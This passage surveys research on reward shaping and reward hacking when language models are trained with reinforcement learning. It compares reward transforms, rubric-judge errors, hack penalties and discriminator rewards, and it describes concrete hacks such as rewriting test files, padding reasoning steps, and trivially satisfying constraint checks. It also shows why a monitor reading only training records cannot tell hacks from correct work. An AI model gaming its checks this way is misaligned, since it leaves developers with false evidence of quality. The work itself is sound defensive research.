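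The table lists five common transforms. Here *r* is the raw score, μ and *s* are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve.

| Transform | Reward used in training | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | *r*, but no lower than μ − *s* and no higher than μ + *s* | Moves with μ |
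| Min-max scaling | (*r* − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 0 to 1 |
| Standardising | (*r* − μ)/*s* | No limits |
| Log-sigmoid | log sigmoid(*r* − r_ref) | Below 0, no lower limit |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | sigmoid(*r* − r_ref) | 0 to 1 |

At any given moment, min-max scaling and standardising only shift and stretch the scores. The shift doesn't affect the optimum, since every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount. Dividing the scores by *c* has the same effect as multiplying β by *c*:

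E[*r*/*c*] − β · KL = (1/*c*) · (E[*r*] − *c*β · KL)

If the raw scores span 20 points, min-max scaling with β = 0.005 is equivalent to using the raw scores with β = 0.1. The other three transforms are nonlinear, so they also change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

### The log-sigmoid transform

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid transform from the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models follow. In that model, a person prefers a response with reward *r* to a reference response with reward r_ref with probability sigmoid(*r* − r_ref). Suppose a response counts as good if it wins that comparison. To sample from the reference policy's good responses, the trained policy should multiply each response's reference probability by its probability of being good. The optimum under a KL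 penalty of weight β multiplies the reference probability by e^(reward/β), so at β = 1 the right reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good, log sigmoid(*r* − r_ref).

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so training on raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is only 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a reward model probably can't measure it.

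For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt. In their experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence. It also made the model less likely to answer in lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored too highly.

Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid had no effect, and applying the log-sigmoid with the same threshold for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a single threshold can be too low for one prompt and too high for another.

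The transform also helps when a response has to do well in two respects. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of being good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and response B has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the log-sigmoid rewards favour A by a factor of about 1.8 at β = 1, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities.

### Preference as Reward and its design rules

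Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose that a transformed reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, PAR, drops the logarithm and uses sigmoid(*r* − r_ref) directly. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats one sampled from the reference policy. PAR averages over ten reference responses by default, but a single response worked about as well.

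In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a similar bounded reward, the share of reference responses that a response outscores. They prove that training on this reward with a KL penalty gives the best trade-off between divergence and win rate as measured by the reward model. They also report less reward hacking.

The slope of PAR's reward is sigmoid × (1 − sigmoid), which shows how much a small rise in the raw score is worth:

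| Score gap, *r* − r_ref | PAR reward | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Log-sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | −0.002 | 0.0025 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so the typical gap is near 0, where PAR is steepest. At a gap of 6, a further rise adds only 1% as much reward as it would at 0. The two transforms differ most on bad responses. The log-sigmoid reward still rises steeply as these responses improve, while PAR adds little reward for turning a terrible response into a merely bad one.

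Fu and colleagues tested the first rule by capping the raw reward. Lower caps reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as did a larger KL coefficient. For the second rule, they compared several S-shaped curves, and those centred on the reference score did better than uncentred ones. They also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which has a slope of only 0.0004 at a gap of 0. The policy trained with it learned slowly and then began reward hacking. This curve differs from PAR in both position and steepness, so the test can't show which matters. Fu and colleagues say it is still an open question how fast the reward should rise.

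Data in the PAR paper suggest that PAR levels off rather late. The reward model's preference probabilities tracked the win rate up to about 0.8 and became less reliable beyond that. PAR reaches 0.8 at a reward gap of 1.4, where its slope is still 64% of the maximum.

### Why large rewards destabilise the critic

PPO's critic learns to predict the return, the total reward still to come, by minimising the squared error of its predictions. If rewards are large, returns vary widely and the errors are large. A bad critic can then cause large policy updates in the wrong direction.

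van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain why the size of the rewards matters so much to a neural network. If the returns double, the errors double, and so do the weights the last layer needs. The updates to earlier layers depend on the product of the two, so they quadruple.

Fu and colleagues prove that if every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later tokens. They used γ = 0.999, so the limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain anything. A tighter limit follows from the fact that PPO adds the shaped reward only at the last token. Leaving aside the KL terms, the return under PAR or min-max scaling therefore lies between 0 and 1, and its variance is at most 0.25.

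Other evidence suggests that scaling down the reward mostly compensates for a poorly trained critic. In the simulated robotics experiments of *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), reward scaling helped when the critic took 1 or 10 training steps per round, but had no significant effect with 100 steps. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO training on language models looked much the same with and without reward scaling.

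Developers can also fix the critic directly. Among other changes, *EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives less weight in the critic's loss to prompts whose returns vary widely. Training remained stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks, and the best scores were 2% to 15% higher than ordinary PPO's.

### The comparison with seven other methods

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the raw reward and seven other methods. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from the preference dataset UltraFeedback Binarized. Their reward model picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. Four of the seven methods transform the score, and the other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates quality from length, and Reg adds a regularisation term to the reward model's training.

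The researchers tested each model after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions, an LLM judge compared each model's responses with those of the starting model. The win rate below corrects for response length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Method | Win rate, length-controlled | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
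| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardising | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means training ruined the model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a model trained on the raw reward wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens".

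The results support the first design rule better than the second. Min-max scaling doesn't level off at all, yet it came within four points of PAR, and the published table has no error bars. Clipping probably failed because its ceiling follows the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores, so the reward has no fixed limit.

Comparing PAR with the raw reward's 0.1% win rate also overstates how much PAR can help a careful developer, because that figure comes from the end of a run whose win rate had been higher earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. PAR mainly makes the choice of stopping point less important. When they continued training with the three best methods for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high.

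The judge, DeepSeek-V3, is a language model and could share some of the reward model's biases. Fu and colleagues checked a different judge, GPT-5-nano, which they used in later experiments. Two of them rated 200 pairs of responses from PAR training and agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. This agreement is reassuring about GPT-5-nano's overall accuracy, but the check didn't cover DeepSeek-V3 or any of the rival methods. The choice of judge hardly affects a difference as large as 0.1% against 70.8%, but it might affect the gap between PAR and min-max scaling.

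### Smaller gains under GRPO

The later experiments compared PAR only with the raw reward, using four models and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations. Under PPO, PAR prevented severe failures in Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen3-4B-Base was stable with or without it. Under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic, Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of 40% when trained on the raw reward and about 74% when trained with PAR.

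PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Gemma2-2B was stable with both the raw reward and PAR. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended at 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with the raw reward (84%) than with PAR (81%). Llama reached 74%, higher than with either reward, using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model.

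Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic. GRPO's normalisation may also be responsible. Suppose a group has three responses with score gaps of 6, 7 and 8. PAR compresses their rewards into a range of only 0.002, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny. The advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw scores. GRPO therefore still pushes the policy towards higher scores almost as strongly as it would without PAR, in the region where PAR was supposed to remove that pressure.

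PAR still has an effect when a group contains both low and high scores. With gaps of 0, 2 and 6, the middle response has an advantage of −0.27 on the raw scores and +0.41 with PAR. Training therefore encourages a decent answer that it would otherwise have discouraged.

### No effect on 0/1 rewards under GRPO

With a 0/1 verifier, there is no curve to bend. Any transform *T* turns the two rewards into *T*(0) and *T*(1), which is the same as

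*T*(0) + [*T*(1) − *T*(0)] · R

Flattening a verifier's accept-or-reject reward only shifts and rescales it. PAR, for example, multiplies the difference between the rewards for acceptance and rejection by 0.23, whether or not the verifier accepted the reference response.

GRPO cancels even that. *ViRA* (2026), which trains models to examine very large images, proves that GRPO's advantages don't change if all the rewards in a group are shifted or multiplied by a positive number. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages for 0/1 rewards. If the verifier accepts a fraction *p* of the group, they are

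√((1 − *p*)/*p*) for accepted responses and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for rejected ones

With a 0/1 reward, GRPO's normalised advantages depend only on *p*, the fraction of sampled responses that score 1, so no increasing transform of the reward can affect GRPO. The same problem arises for methods that give some prompts more weight by multiplying their rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO's normalisation cancels such weights if the rewards are binary, but not a nonlinear transform of graded scores.

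In PPO with a KL penalty in the reward, rescaling a 0/1 reward changes its weight relative to the penalty. Adjusting β has the same effect, and neither changes the hacked share at the optimum.

### A wrong ranking stays wrong

All five transforms are monotone, so a response with a higher raw score never gets a lower reward. If a hack outscores an honest answer, no monotone transform can reverse their order. At best, a cap below both scores gives them the same reward, as a 0/1 verifier would, and the optimal policy then produces the two in the same proportion as the reference policy.

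Suppose an honest answer has a score gap of 2 and a hack has a gap of 6. At β = 0.5, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the hack over the honest answer by about 3,000 at the optimum. PAR reduces the factor to 1.3. However, Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main comparison, where even PAR's factor is about 14 billion. PAR probably succeeded there because its flat slope slows the policy's progress towards the hack, since a safer optimum can't explain the result. This fits their conclusion that PAR delays reward hacking.

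A monotone transform preserves the ranking of individual responses but can reverse the ranking of *policies*. For example, one policy might have a gap of 2 on every prompt, and another a gap of 6 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest. The second has the higher average raw score, 2.5 against 2, but under PAR the first has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.63. Flattening therefore reduces the incentive to pursue extreme scores on some prompts at the expense of others.

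### Real differences that a low cap hides

A cap limits extreme scores whether they come from hacks or from excellent answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that telling excellent responses from merely good ones matters most in training. In its theoretical model, a reward that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly is nearly as good as a perfect one at moderate divergences. If the reward reverses the order of the top half instead, the policy's win rate against the reference falls back towards 50% as the KL penalty weakens.

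Their solution is to improve the scores at the top by having GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent responses and add whatever distinguished them to the rubric. On medical prompts, this raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the gain shows better agreement with GPT-4.1 but not necessarily better medical answers. A low cap on the reward would remove the distinctions that such a rubric adds.

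*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how capping the reward affects scores when a reward model steers a fixed language model as it writes. With one steering method, the average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the raw reward and 2.96 with a capped one, so the cap removed nearly all the benefit. With another method, the cap raised the score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29.

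They also prove that hiding differences between responses can be optimal. If the reward must stay between 0 and some maximum, and the reward model is accurate, the best reward gives the maximum to every response whose quality is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. For each prompt, the threshold is the average quality of the resulting policy's responses. A smoothed version of this rule scored 3.37 and 3.40 with the two methods, better than either the raw or the capped reward. This suggests that where the reward levels off matters more than whether it does, although the theorem doesn't apply to a reward model that overrates hacks.

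Clipping rewards can raise or lower an agent's score, as Atari games show. Early Atari systems clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings would work for all the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but an agent trained with clipping received the same reward for eating one as for eating a pellet. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method that rescales the critic's targets, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the agent trained without clipping rushed to destroy the valuable mothership and reach the next level. It scored fewer points than the agent trained with clipping, which shot at everything else.

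## Adding terms to the reward

A monotone transform cannot lift an honest answer above a hack that outscores it. An added term can, because it brings in something the verifier's verdict leaves out, such as the length of a response or the quality of its reasoning. Training then uses

R′(*x*, *y*) = R(*x*, *y*) + λF(*x*, *y*)

where F is the new term and λ its weight. The policy optimises the whole sum, so it can learn to exploit F as well as R.

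### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

Researchers originally added terms to the reward to speed up learning when the real reward comes rarely. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments, the agent earned a bonus for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reports that the agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Part of each lap headed towards the goal, so the agent could keep earning the bonus without reaching the goal.

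Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. Their method starts from a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state. The added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, the agent would then pay back on the far side of each circle exactly what it had earned on the near side.

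Over an episode that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, the discounted terms add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(*s*_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials in between are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. Every policy's average reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added term guarantees this.

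*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out that, for a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, each action appends a token, and γ is usually 1. A potential-based term therefore adds the same constant, −Φ(*x*), to the total reward for every response to a prompt. The term may still help PPO, which can use a reward at each token to learn sooner which tokens mattered. But if GRPO receives only the total for each response, it subtracts the constant along with the group's mean, and the term has no effect.

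The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If a hack earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0, the hack still leads by 1 after shaping. A remedy for reward hacking has to change which policy is optimal, so it can't keep this guarantee.

### Format and length

Format terms reward things like putting the answer inside the right tags, so that an answer matcher can find it. They are easier to satisfy than correctness, and Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised models optimised them at the expense of accuracy. GRPO limits this harm if the format is easy, because once every response in a group earns the bonus, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it.

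Length penalties counter the verbosity that reward models and judges tend to overrate, but they can also train a model not to attempt hard problems. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.0005. A correct solution of 600 tokens then scores 0.7, while one of 3,000 tokens scores −0.5. If a problem takes 3,000 tokens to solve, the model scores higher with a short wrong answer, which gets almost 0. Penalising only the tokens above some limit avoids this, provided solutions to the hardest problems fit within the limit.

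### Rewards for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. Yang and colleagues survey how developers obtain the labels to train one. For the dataset PRM800K, people marked every step by hand. Later projects used rollouts instead, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step and the label is the share of these completions that reach the right answer. Rollout labels cost less, but one study in the survey found that they were often worse than human labels and recommended combining the two.

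The way a developer combines the step scores determines what the policy learns. In this example, a solution has four steps, one of them probably faulty:

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| The same, with the faulty step corrected to 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The same as the first, plus ten restatements scoring 0.95 each | 12.5 | 0.89 | 0.3 |

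With the sum, padding raises the reward far more than correcting the mistake does, because every harmless extra step adds to the total. With the mean, padding raises it almost as much as the correction does. An extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so padding gains nothing. The minimum also suits mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. However, a model can raise the minimum by leaving out the faulty step, if the reward model doesn't detect the gap.

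Potential-based shaping can also stop padding. A rollout label estimates the probability of success from a given point, so it can serve as a potential, and each step can be rewarded by the change in that probability. A restatement leaves the probability unchanged, so it earns nothing. If these rewards replace the final verdict, they add up to the verdict minus a constant. But the verifier also determines which rollouts succeed, so a step that sets up a hack is rewarded for raising the probability of acceptance.

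### Rubrics: fooling the judge and satisfying the rubric

With a rubric, the whole reward is made of added terms. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*_*k*, and a judge sets *g*_*k* to 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is Σ*w*_*k**g*_*k* / Σ*w*_*k*. The rubric results that Gupta and Joshi report come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which separates mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric.

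The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

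| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The levels are hard to interpret, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random also produces new credits that are wrong. The rise under the weak judge is more informative, because it suggests that the policy was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. Results from an outside test, HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support this interpretation. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained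 with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36.0%, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, it credited something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single ones might therefore help both judges, though the study did not try it.

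Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses, and measure how much less likely those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as long as training is teaching the policy to follow the rubric. Its movements correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very near it.

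A better judge did not solve the other problem. With the strong judge and medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. The same panel members produced the earlier figure of 78.4% in favour of the original model when they compared answers without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

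The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Responses grew longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration was trained only once. All the judges were language models, which may share blind spots.

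*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, sycophancy and verbosity among the other exploits researchers have found. It mentions updating the rubric during training and adding negative criteria as partial remedies. Negative criteria address the imbalance directly, but a criterion such as "makes no false claims" helps only if the judge can recognise a false claim.

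### Penalties for recognised hacks

A developer who already knows what a hack looks like can add a penalty for it to the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *IR³* for models that have already gone through RLHF. They first train a network to pick out the RLHF model's response from a set in which the other responses come from the model before RLHF. The network's score is then a reconstruction of the reward that RLHF optimised. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, splits this score into a sum of contributions.

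The researchers then need about 100 to 500 responses that somebody has labelled as hacks. They flag each feature that raises the score on these responses by at least two standard deviations more than usual. For a model with a bias towards long answers, the flagged features included restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. Further training uses the reward

R_clean − ηR_hack

where R_hack is the contribution of the flagged features, R_clean is the rest and η sets the penalty. The table compares this with other remedies. The first two columns of results come from an experiment in which a known reward stood in for true quality, and the last from a model that had become too cautious.

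| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The model trained with the penalty also refused slightly more of the genuinely harmful requests, 91.2% compared with 89.8%. The comparison with the other remedies somewhat favours *IR³*, because they had no labelled hacks to learn from. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing such examples limits the method to hacks that someone has anticipated.

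Hacks that the detector misses become more common as the KL penalty weakens. In the earlier example with a judge, accepted errors scored 1.0 and correct answers 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 for each recognised error reverses that order. At β = 0.1, if the detector misses one error in ten, accepted errors at the optimum fall from 55.2% of responses to 11.5%. At β = 0.05 they still make up 47.7%, and the detector misses nearly all of them.

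### Clipping the term and paying it only for correct responses

Two safeguards can keep a policy from maximising an added term for its own sake. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies both to a bonus for maths solutions that differ from the others in their group. One version of the bonus measures the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution.

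The researchers present the bonus as potential-based, with diversity as the potential, and conclude that it cannot change the optimal policy. But they don't set the potential of a finished response to zero. When the bonus is summed over a response, the intermediate potentials cancel but the diversity of the finished response remains. This makes it an ordinary bonus, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

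With *r* as the verifier's 0/1 verdict and σ as a ceiling, their reward is

*r*′ = *r* + λ · min(F, σ) · *r*

The ceiling limits how much any response can gain from being unusual, and the final *r* means that rejected responses get no bonus. λ also decreases as training proceeds.

Capping the bonus isn't enough under GRPO. If λσ is below 1, no rejected response can outscore an accepted one, but the verifier may reject every response to a hard problem. The rewards in that group then differ only in their bonuses. GRPO's normalisation turns even differences of 0.01 into advantages of the usual size, so the model learns to be different instead of correct. If only accepted responses receive the bonus, every response in such a group gets a reward of 0 and there is no update.

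Hu and colleagues tested this by changing which responses received the bonus. When they gave it to all responses, or only to wrong ones, test accuracy fell severely and responses became much longer, since adding length was an easy way to look different. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore the accuracy. Giving the bonus only to correct responses, with the measure based on formulas, produced an average of 43.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a raised clipping limit and no bonus.

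Here "correct" means that the verifier accepted the response, which for maths answers nearly always means that the answer is right. With a looser verifier, hacks would also receive the bonus. Giving the bonus only to accepted responses keeps the added term from overriding the verifier's verdict, but it doesn't correct the verifier's mistakes. To do that, the added term has to be lower for hacks than for honest answers.

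### Checking that a response still answers the request

Rule checks for instruction following show how an added term can do this without another judge. Each prompt combines a request *x* with constraints *c* that the rules check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* describes a case where DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. The model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Strong judges gave this response 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

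The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. When the checks were the only reward, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Bayes' rule shows what the reward left out. The probability of a response given both the request and the constraints satisfies

log p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log p(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*c* | *x*)

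The last term is the same for every response. The checks stand in for the first term on the right, but nothing stands in for log p(*y* | *x*), which measures how plausible the response is given only the request. The frozen reference model can estimate this term as the average log-probability per token of *y* given only *x*.

Simply adding a bonus for this likelihood led to a new hack. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the model wrote long, repetitive answers. The researchers' method, CALIF, therefore rewards a likelihood within a range. Before training, the reference model writes one response with the constraints and one without them, and the likelihoods of the two, given only the request, become the lower and upper bounds. A response between the bounds earns a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. Below the range it keeps only its reward from the checks, and above the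 range it earns nothing. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality (out of 10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

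A bonus of only 0.1 probably has such a large effect because of GRPO's normalisation. When all responses in a group satisfy the same number of constraints, the bonus alone can determine which ones training reinforces.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. At β = 0.05, it kept quality at 3.98, but the model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, barely more than before training.

CALIF also loses more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction that comes from training on the checks alone, reaching 34.6% across the five configurations. Much of the lost gain probably had little value. Where training turned a failing response into a passing one, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checks alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. On three other benchmarks with rubrics, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone did so in 14. CALIF assumes that the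 reference model already answers requests well, because that model's likelihoods define the acceptable range.

### Rewarding resemblance to demonstrations

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) learns the missing term from demonstrations of good work. Alongside the policy, it trains a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration rather than the policy's own output. The reward is the verdict multiplied by this probability, *r* · D, so only accepted responses can benefit from resembling the demonstrations.

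The discriminator keeps learning during training, which allows it to react to new hacks. An ideal discriminator would output

D = ρ/(ρ + π)

where ρ is how common a kind of response is among the demonstrations and π is how common it is among the policy's accepted responses. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations are hacks and the policy has come to hack 90% of the time. A hack then earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest solution earns 0.9, so training pushes the policy back. The two rewards are equal when the policy hacks as often as the demonstrations do.

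The researchers tested this on Countdown-Code, the number puzzles in which the model can rewrite the test file. They used 15,000 training examples and first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of which were hacks. Ordinary RLVR then led to hacking in more than 96% of responses, whether they used no KL penalty or set β to 0.001 or 0.01. With the discriminator, hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to 1% by the end, while accuracy on the real puzzles rose from 20% to 60%.

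The KL penalty probably failed because the reference model already produced the hack. Even if it did so in only one of every hundred responses, a policy could hack every time and incur a penalty of no more than 0.05 at β = 0.01, compared with a reward of 1.

Multiplying the two rewards mattered here. If the developer adds them, a hack that the discriminator recognises with certainty still earns 1 + 0, while an honest attempt that fails earns at most 0 + D, where D is the discriminator's score and is less than 1. A model that can't yet solve the puzzle therefore does better by hacking. With multiplication, both earn 0. Damani and colleagues found that adding the rewards did much worse than multiplying them on the puzzles but about equally well on a bug-fixing task, where it was easier to both pass the tests and resemble the demonstrations.

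The bug-fixing results are better evidence of human-likeness than the puzzle results because people wrote the bug-fixing demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, similar to ordinary RLVR, but the model made small edits like a human programmer, while the RLVR model tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, more than half of the RLVR model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. The discriminator kept the stories closer to the human mix of tones, but their win rate with an LLM judge was slightly lower.

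The discriminator can also rely on the wrong differences between the demonstrations and the policy's outputs. When it was given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, which fluctuated widely in the policy's stories during training. Giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable. Choosing what to show the discriminator is harder for code, because a correct solution unlike any in the demonstrations is also easy to identify as the policy's, and the discriminator then lowers its reward just as it would for a hack.

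## What human review tells training that the verifier cannot

To tell an unusual correct solution from a hack, somebody or something has to check whether it works. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run can't supply this information, however detailed it is. Audits can, and a few can change the outcome of training if the developer allocates them well.

### Two accounts of the same training run

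Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of program, A and B. In one world both are correct, while in another A is correct and B is a hack. If the same training procedure runs in both worlds, with the same starting model, prompts and random choices, the policy first samples the same programs in each. The verifier accepts the same ones, because its verdicts don't depend on whether B is a hack. The updates and later samples are therefore also the same, and the two runs produce identical records of every response, verdict, probability and gradient.

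A monitor that reads only this record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. If the monitor uses randomness, its chance of detecting the hacks equals its chance of a false alarm. Training for longer doesn't help, because the new entries are also the same in both worlds.

Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which responses are hacks. An account in which response A is correct and response B is a hack fits the record, but so does the account with those labels swapped, and both contain hacks. Any guess about whether a particular one of these accepted responses is a hack is right in one account and wrong in the other. The monitor's error probabilities under the two accounts therefore add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

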